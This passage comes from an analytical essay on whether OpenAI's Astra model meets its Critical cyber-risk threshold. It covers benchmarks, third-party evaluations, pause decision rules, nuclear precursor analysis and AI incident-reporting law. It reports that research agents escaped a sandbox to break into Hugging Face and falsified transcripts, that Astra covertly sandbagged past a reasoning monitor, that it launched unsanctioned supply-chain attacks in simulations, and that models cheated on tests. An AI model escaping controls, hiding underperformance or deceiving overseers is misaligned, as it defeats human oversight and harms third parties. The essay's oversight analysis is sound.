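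Contamination is not the only reason for the drop from 100 to 39 per cent. The newer test measures how often a model gains full control of the running program and, unlike ExploitBench, gives no partial credit. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules.

Both tests give the model a known flaw, but the exploit condition in OpenAI's threshold also requires the model to find new ones. The most relevant result was therefore an unplanned one from the newer test, in which Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in its attacks.

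| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known V8 flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 | Exploit 20 recent V8 flaws | 39.0% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in 869 tasks | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program operates without its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws in 22 software targets | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

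ExploitGym is the test OpenAI's agents were taking when they escaped in July. For Astra, OpenAI used a revised version that blocked the kind of route those agents had used, by keeping agents offline and preventing them from installing packages during a run.

Sandbox Bench gives the best evidence that Astra's abilities were broad. OpenAI modelled the benchmark's targets on software in its internal systems, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. At least nine of Astra's ten successes therefore involved flaws that the software's makers had not fixed. But OpenAI says that other layers of protection surround these components, so its security doesn't depend on them alone.

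Astra scored much better than Sol, which OpenAI rated High, but a reader can't tell what score would have left Astra at High too. OpenAI states a pass mark for each of its biological tests in the same document, but none for the hacking tests.

### The browser and the operating system

OpenAI's own security experts also set Astra to work on real, widely used software. They gave it a goal, the target's source code and some common research tools. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but not suggest ideas or steer the research.

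Astra took 29 hours to find several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into a working attack. The experts discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which it did in another 12 hours. OpenAI says that when the browser opened a file, the finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the other test, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

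These results come closer to the threshold's wording than any benchmark score. They also show how OpenAI handles some questions its policy leaves open. For example, OpenAI still counted the test as autonomous even though the experts gave Astra a second instruction after noticing the problem with the browser. That seems fair, because the instruction made the target harder and did not help Astra reach it.

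OpenAI also let Astra use up to 64 *subagents*, helper agents that work on parts of a task, and credited the result to the model. OpenAI would therefore be inconsistent if it dismissed the July break-in only because a group of agents carried it out. It could still argue that hundreds of separately launched agents are different from one agent with helpers.

OpenAI says its experts supervised "several" tests of this kind but describes only these two successes. It does not report how many other targets Astra attempted or how Sol did on the same browser and operating system. As with the July break-in, it also does not report how often attempts failed.

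### What Irregular found

Irregular, the contractor whose test scenario led several developers' models to attack a real website, also tested Astra. Its results are the closest thing to outside confirmation of the designation, but they confirm only part of it.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a main test of 226 challenges involving current software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, a common browser and a modern mobile phone. It also completed nine of ten long simulated attacks at least once, and its average success rate was 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for Sol.

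Irregular concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but also found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group. The browser test ran without a sandbox that ordinary users have, so Astra's attack would not have been enough to take over a normal browser.

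This and OpenAI's finding that Astra could break into a hardened browser could both be correct, though they appear to contradict each other, if the targets, time limits or definitions differed. OpenAI's threshold requires "hardened" targets, while Irregular wrote "fully hardened". If the two terms mean the same thing, Irregular's tests did not show that the model was Critical. If a standard, well-protected browser counts as hardened, OpenAI's tests showed that it was.

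Irregular did not say whether Astra was Critical. It worked with OpenAI on the evaluation and thanked the company for its commitment to testing, so it was not fully independent. This makes it more notable that Irregular reported a limit on Astra's abilities that does not help OpenAI's case.

### Did Astra's tests meet the wording?

One browser and one operating system easily count as "many" systems if the threshold counts installations, since both were widely deployed, but not if it counts products. OpenAI's launch page refers to hardened "browsers" and "operating-systems", but the system card describes one of each.

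Sandbox Bench and Irregular's tests add roughly a dozen targets, which were products with flaws unknown to the public. But many of these were smaller components, and OpenAI does not describe them all as hardened or critical. OpenAI can make a reasonable case for "many hardened real-world critical systems" only by combining strong evidence from two targets with weaker evidence from the others.

| Phrase in the threshold | The July break-in | Astra's tests |
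|---|---|---|
| "many" | New flaws in two places | Two major products, and roughly a dozen lesser or less protected ones |
| "hardened" | Disputed | Good evidence for one browser and one operating system |
| "all severity levels" | No severity scores | High-severity browser flaws, but no account of the full range |
| "critical systems" | A hosting company's live servers | Widely used software, with no reported test on industrial or financial systems |
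| "without human intervention" | No human directed the attack | Experts supervised and corrected one target |
| "end-to-end" attack | A real attack on a real company | Simulated attacks, plus two real products in a laboratory |

OpenAI does not say which of the threshold's two conditions Astra met. Its summary of the result, which mentions flaws "across many well-protected systems", follows the exploit condition. The July experts had a better case under the attack condition.

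OpenAI demanded stronger evidence for Astra than the critics had in July. The targets were harder to attack than Hugging Face, OpenAI's experts recorded what help Astra received, and OpenAI could compare Astra with Sol on most of the tests. But OpenAI was hardly stricter about the wording of the Critical threshold. Its published case for Astra leaves open the doubt about severity that Tyler Johnston raised in July, and it meets the threshold only if "many" is read generously.

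OpenAI therefore can't easily reject the July claim by reading the exploit condition strictly, since Astra might fail the same test. A better argument is that breaking into a current browser and a hardened operating system is much stronger evidence of exceptional skill than breaking into a company whose defences nobody outside has measured.

### What designed tests can do that an incident can't

A designed test lets people count failures as well as successes. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK institute AISI, reports how an earlier Anthropic model performed on simulated attacks with many steps. On one practice network, or *range*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs.

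Three of the ten runs succeeded, an observed rate of 30 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. Three or more successes would occur less than 2.5 per cent of the time if the true rate were below that range, as would three or fewer if it were above. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the range would narrow to about 21 to 40 per cent.

Testers can also compare models by giving them the same task. Astra's 10 successes on Sandbox Bench are more informative because Sol attempted the same 22 targets and succeeded once. The July break-in can't be used to compare the two models in this way because their agents shared their findings.

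Tests on practice networks are less realistic because the networks have only the defences that their designers include. A model can also do well by exploiting the test itself. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one AISI study tried shortcuts or forbidden actions in hacking tests. OpenAI tried to control for this on ExploitGym by using a second model to check that each success came from the intended flaw. On ExploitBench, however, Astra attacked through a flaw other than the intended one and still achieved the result that earns full marks.

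A model that recognises a test could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of dangerous-knowledge questions and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the affected answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

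That experiment does not show that Astra underperformed without being told to. It also does not weaken the Critical designation, because sandbagging would make a model look less capable than it is. Sandbagging would be a much bigger problem if a future model of this kind scored below Critical, and OpenAI would then have to show that the model was not sandbagging.

This objection is weaker for real incidents, but it still applies. The July agents, for example, attacked a real company while taking a test, and they knew they were being graded.

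#### Two tests with opposite results

AISI later tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assigned task. On 28 September, it reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks*, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and OpenAI's filters against hacking were switched off.

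These figures combine capability and propensity, since a model has to both start the attack and finish it. Astra's 29.2 per cent may therefore understate how often it could have succeeded if told to attack. Sol may have scored lower because it was less skilled, less willing or both.

OpenAI had built its own test of the same tendency and found the opposite. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. On the launch page, OpenAI reports that Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards and Astra in none. (The post of 1 September had given 56 per cent for Sol.)

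The two scenarios were different, so both results could be right. Astra may have learned to behave well in the kind of situation that caused trouble in July without becoming equally careful elsewhere. It may also have recognised one test more easily than the other. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability". AISI's result, published 19 days later, supports that warning.

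Running a single test many times can make its result look more general than it is. A thousand more runs of OpenAI's scenario might have confirmed that Astra behaved well there without revealing what AISI found. An incident has this weakness to a greater degree, because it covers one situation, usually only once.

### The critics' reply

Critics can accept all this evidence about Astra and still object that OpenAI was too slow. In July, Nathan Calvin asked whether OpenAI would have Critical-grade safeguards before it continued with the internal research model behind the break-in. OpenAI publicly invoked the Critical threshold only two weeks later, and it did so for Astra, after tests that outsiders could not see. The research model's successful attack on a real company seems at least as good a reason to say that it might be Critical as a few days of internal results were for Astra.

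After the break-in, OpenAI stopped using that model on 25 July and later paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. During the week of the 7 August announcement, a member of its technical staff said at the Black Hat security conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. The critics therefore have a stronger case about the missing assessment than about a complete failure to slow down.

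OpenAI has not been entirely consistent about why it acted. Fortune reports that on 18 August the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had shown how urgent they were. In the system card, OpenAI gave the break-in a larger role, writing that it had introduced strict controls afterwards to deal with weaknesses the incident had revealed, and had strengthened them once it suspected that Astra might be Critical.

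### Can OpenAI judge itself?

Some critics doubt that OpenAI should be making these decisions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the company, argued the day after Astra's release that OpenAI was not trustworthy or responsible enough to control the technology it was building. In *Pause OpenAI, now*, Marcus (2026) was less alarmed by the break-in itself, which he thought looked somewhat worse than it was because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. One of his main complaints was that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, a change OpenAI itself reported.

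That complaint is about whether OpenAI could release Astra safely, and does little to show that the company was wrong to call the model Critical. OpenAI made both judgements in its post of 1 September, but they don't warrant equal suspicion.

OpenAI accepted stricter duties and delayed parts of Astra's development when it called the model Critical, though the label may also have had some advertising value. But OpenAI had a much more direct interest in finding that its safeguards were good enough, because that finding allowed it to sell the model. It published only a summary of the report behind the safeguards finding, and said it had withheld details that might help attackers.

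No outside body appears to have published its own finding that Astra meets the Critical threshold. AISI had published general assessments of the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but by late October its blog listed none for Astra. The system card includes AISI's tests of how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but AISI had limited time for them and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* relied on a blog post and a staff briefing from OpenAI for its account of the designation, so it was not an independent assessment.

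The makers of the browser and operating system could provide a more useful check. OpenAI says it has sent them Astra's findings but has withheld the names of the products while some systems may still be vulnerable. Once the makers have fixed the flaws, they could confirm whether the flaws were new, how serious they were, and whether the attacks worked against the products' normal protections. They would not need an opinion on OpenAI's policy to do this. Outsiders would still need OpenAI's records to find out how much help Astra had and how many other targets it failed to break into.

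## What should follow from an incident while the threshold question is open?

A developer can have good reason to pause work on a model without being able to prove that it is Critical. Proof matters for the rating, but the decision to pause also depends on how much harm would come from pausing unnecessarily and from continuing if the model is Critical.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose the probability that a model is Critical is *p*. If the developer pauses and the model is not Critical, it loses *C*, the cost of a needless pause. If it carries on and the model is Critical, it loses *L*, the extra loss from failing to pause. The expected cost of pausing is therefore (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected cost of carrying on is *pL*. Pausing is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

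*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is twenty times *C*, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Over 21 incidents at exactly that probability, a developer that always paused would expect to pause needlessly 20 times and to avoid one loss. The needless pauses would total 20*C*, the same as the loss avoided, so the developer would break even.

The ratio of twenty is invented, as were the assessor's estimates in the earlier example. Her final estimate was between 24 and 56 per cent, depending on how hard she thought the attack had been. Both figures are above the 5 per cent cut-off, so she should want a pause even before she settles how hard the attack was. But her starting estimate of 20 per cent was also above the cut-off, so she should have wanted a pause before the break-in too.

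The cut-off also depends on what the developer would stop. Suppose locking away one unreleased model loses 1 unit of value, halting all frontier training loses 25, and either step would avoid a loss of 100. The cut-off is then about 1 per cent for locking away the model and 20 per cent for halting all training. A developer could reasonably lock the model away on the first day and wait for better evidence before stopping everything else.

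#### Where the rule breaks down

The main difficulty is that nobody knows *L*. OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage as severe harm, but a Critical model may not cause any. Suppose two more weeks of work on such a model carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of $200 billion in damage. *L* is then $200 million, and if a two-week pause costs $10 million, the cut-off is again about 5 per cent. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, *L* is only $2 million and the cut-off rises to about 83 per cent. No published evidence favours either estimate. Treating *L* as practically infinite doesn't help, because the developer could then never restart work.

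The rule also treats each incident separately. At a cut-off of 5 per cent, most pauses will turn out to be needless, and staff who have been through several may start to dismiss alarms. If every reported incident leads to an expensive pause, a developer has a reason not to look for incidents or not to report them.

Stopping one company may also not remove *L*, because its competitors may carry on. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but Axios reports that it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Anthropic was concerned that one developer might stop to add safeguards while others continued. That is a fair objection to a long halt by one company, but a much weaker objection to locking away a single model that has just broken into another company's systems.

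### Acting without proof

Developers had already taken precautions of this kind when they were unsure about a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include tighter security against theft of the model and filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out earlier models passing the threshold that requires these protections. It said it could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model had passed the threshold.

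OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run code. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model met the company's test for High, which was whether it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies could start selling their products immediately with the extra protections in place. A mistaken rating would have led to some extra security work and some refusals of legitimate questions, so *C* was fairly small. *C* is larger for a precautionary Critical rating because it restricts development as well as release. The two cases show that a developer can act on a threshold without proof, but not that it will do so when acting would delay training.

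### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI began stopping its active ExploitGym runs on 19 July, the day before it linked its agents to the break-in. After that, according to OpenAI's technical report, it blocked ExploitGym from running at all, cut off all outgoing network access from its research containers and removed Artifactory from that environment. It also paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access.

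By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the internal research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the models' weights (the numbers that make them up). Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the internal research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which had been getting little traffic. OpenAI took more than a week to find everything it meant to stop, even within a single family.

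The wider slowdown was less complete. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, while smaller training runs continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* described the pause as "narrower than the word implies". On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

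OpenAI attributed this slowdown to both the incident and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Outsiders can't tell how long it would have lasted with only one of those reasons. The July shutdowns are easier to interpret. They came before OpenAI's finding about Astra, so they must have been a response to what the agents had done.

Anthropic held that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That was a bold claim less than three weeks after Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems, even though those models had been told they were in a simulation.

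#### Was this the Critical response without the label?

| Part of the Critical response | Internal research model | OpenAI's other frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | All training and use stopped by 25 July | Some training stopped for two weeks, and the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Have safeguards in place during development | Weights moved to restricted storage | Stronger isolation and monitoring, with the strictest rules for Astra and cyber models |
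| Make a formal determination | None published | Astra designated on 1 September |

OpenAI therefore gave its other models only part of the treatment it gave the internal research model, though it had no duty to do more for any model that was not Critical.

The missing label still mattered because OpenAI decided when its new protections were good enough to resume work, and in July it had not published a standard that anyone could use to check that decision. It could have announced that it was treating the internal research model as Critical until tests showed otherwise, just as it had treated ChatGPT agent as High. That would have required no proof that the model had crossed the threshold, and would have put the model under rules OpenAI had already written.

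OpenAI could reply that people would have misread the announcement. When the company used the words "cannot rule out" about Astra, several news outlets did report them as a finding. OpenAI could reduce that risk and still rate the model by making the rating provisional, with a review date and a list of the tests that would end it.

#### A default of stopping

OpenAI has since adopted a small version of the decision rule. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the people on call have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, before this rule, on-call staff had let a suspicious ExploitGym run continue. Interrupting one run for a few hours does little harm, so even a fairly low probability of real trouble justifies a pause.

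The monitoring itself is more expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI also says that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim about the alert may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

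### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to judge how serious an event was when nothing terrible happened. It set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A *precursor* is an event or fault that could have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong.

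The method, as NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets it out, works like this:

1. Plant operators send the NRC reports of certain events, as the law requires. A national laboratory compares the reports with a list of criteria and discards about 85 per cent of them.
2. An NRC analyst reviews the rest. A simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions is often enough to show that an event was not a precursor.
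3. For the events that remain, the analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant and changes it to match what happened. Equipment that failed in reality also fails in the model, while everything else keeps its usual chance of failing.
4. The model gives a probability of core damage. The analyst considers whether the crew could have repaired or worked around the faults, and tests the assumptions that are most uncertain.
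5. A second analyst and a manager review the work. If the event is a precursor, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power while one of its two emergency generators is out for repair. Both things have happened, so each has a probability of 1. If the other generator has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and the crew then has a 2 per cent chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and a real model adds up many such sequences.

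The result is a *conditional core damage probability*, meaning the chance of core damage given that the event occurred. If equipment was faulty but nothing set off an emergency, the NRC instead calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The same main cut-offs apply to both figures:

| Probability | Classification |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor (the bar is higher for some reactor shutdowns) |
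| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

In 1996 a transformer short-circuited during a storm at the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina, and the plant lost its outside power. One of its essential electrical circuits had no alternating current for 2 hours and 25 minutes, until operators connected a generator. The core was unharmed, but the NRC put the probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000, which made the event a significant precursor.

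The NRC acts before this analysis is finished. A separate process produces a rougher estimate, normally within several days, which helps the agency decide how thoroughly to inspect the plant. The precursor programme takes longer and covers every fault present at the time, including those nobody was to blame for. AI developers could do the same now, using a quick estimate to guide containment and a slower analysis to guide the formal rating.

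#### What AI lacks

The nuclear method measures how close an event came to disaster rather than what a model can do, so it would not answer the threshold question. An incident involving a mediocre model with access to a sensitive machine might score worse than one involving a far more capable model in a secure sandbox. But a similar figure for AI would help estimate *L*, an input to the decision rule that no one yet has a value for.

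AI developers would first have to agree on what they were trying to prevent. Core damage has a settled meaning, but even within OpenAI there are two definitions of severe harm, with very different minimum death tolls.

They would also need failure rates. Plants test their emergency generators on a schedule, so the NRC has records of how often such equipment fails. No comparable record exists of how often a sandbox holds against a model trying to leave it, and an old figure might be of little use for a more capable model. Unlike generators, the agents in July looked for weak points and told one another about them, so an analyst could not safely multiply the failure rates of several barriers as if the barriers failed independently.

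Investigators could still do a rough version by listing the barriers that held, those that failed, and what else would have had to go wrong for the incident to cause severe harm. At OpenAI, network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but the agent then found a way round them through Artifactory. At Hugging Face, permissions stopped a GPT-5.6 Sol agent from reading a cluster's secrets. Even the NRC has to use judgement where its models are incomplete. Most of them, for example, leave out fires or floods inside the plant.

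### What the law requires after an incident

The nuclear programme depends on plants having to report events. Three sets of rules now impose a similar reporting duty for AI, and under each, an incident can trigger that duty even if nobody has decided which capability level the model has reached.

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. As passed, it defines four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

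- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

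According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if there is an imminent threat.

The Hugging Face incident could qualify only under the last item, since nobody is known to have been hurt. The agents got round OpenAI's controls, and some falsified parts of their transcripts. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. A lawyer could still dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, and whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The second question is nearly as open to argument as the meaning of "hardened" in OpenAI's policy.

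The public may not learn how California treats such cases. CalMatters (2025) reports that people can't obtain incident reports through public records requests, and that the versions sent to legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. The state's first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences will follow from a report.

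The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They have 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, the category closest to the Hugging Face incident. After the initial report, they must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

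The code less clearly covers a model never meant for release. OpenAI's governance framework applies mainly to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases". GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market but played a small part in the break-in. California's rules deal with internal models more directly, since they require an incident report to state whether the incident involved internal use.

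Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the changes as bringing the act into line with California's law, but the act still has a stricter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

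| Rules | Usual deadline for the first report | Shorter deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent threat | In force |
| EU code of practice | 15 days for serious harm | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | Applies to companies that have signed it |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

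None of these reporting duties requires a developer to pause. One advantage of this is that companies have less reason to decide that an event does not qualify than they would if they expected every report to stop their training. The European Commission has tried to reduce that incentive further by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, that this will hold in practice.

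Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in July. OpenAI publicly admitted its part a day after connecting its agents with the break-in, sooner than any of these rules would have required. The delay came earlier, when staff saw agents using a message board in May and decided not to stop a suspicious run in June. Neither event injured anyone, so California's law would probably not have required a report unless the agents' behaviour met the law's test for deception. But the NRC collects reports of faulty equipment even when no emergency follows.
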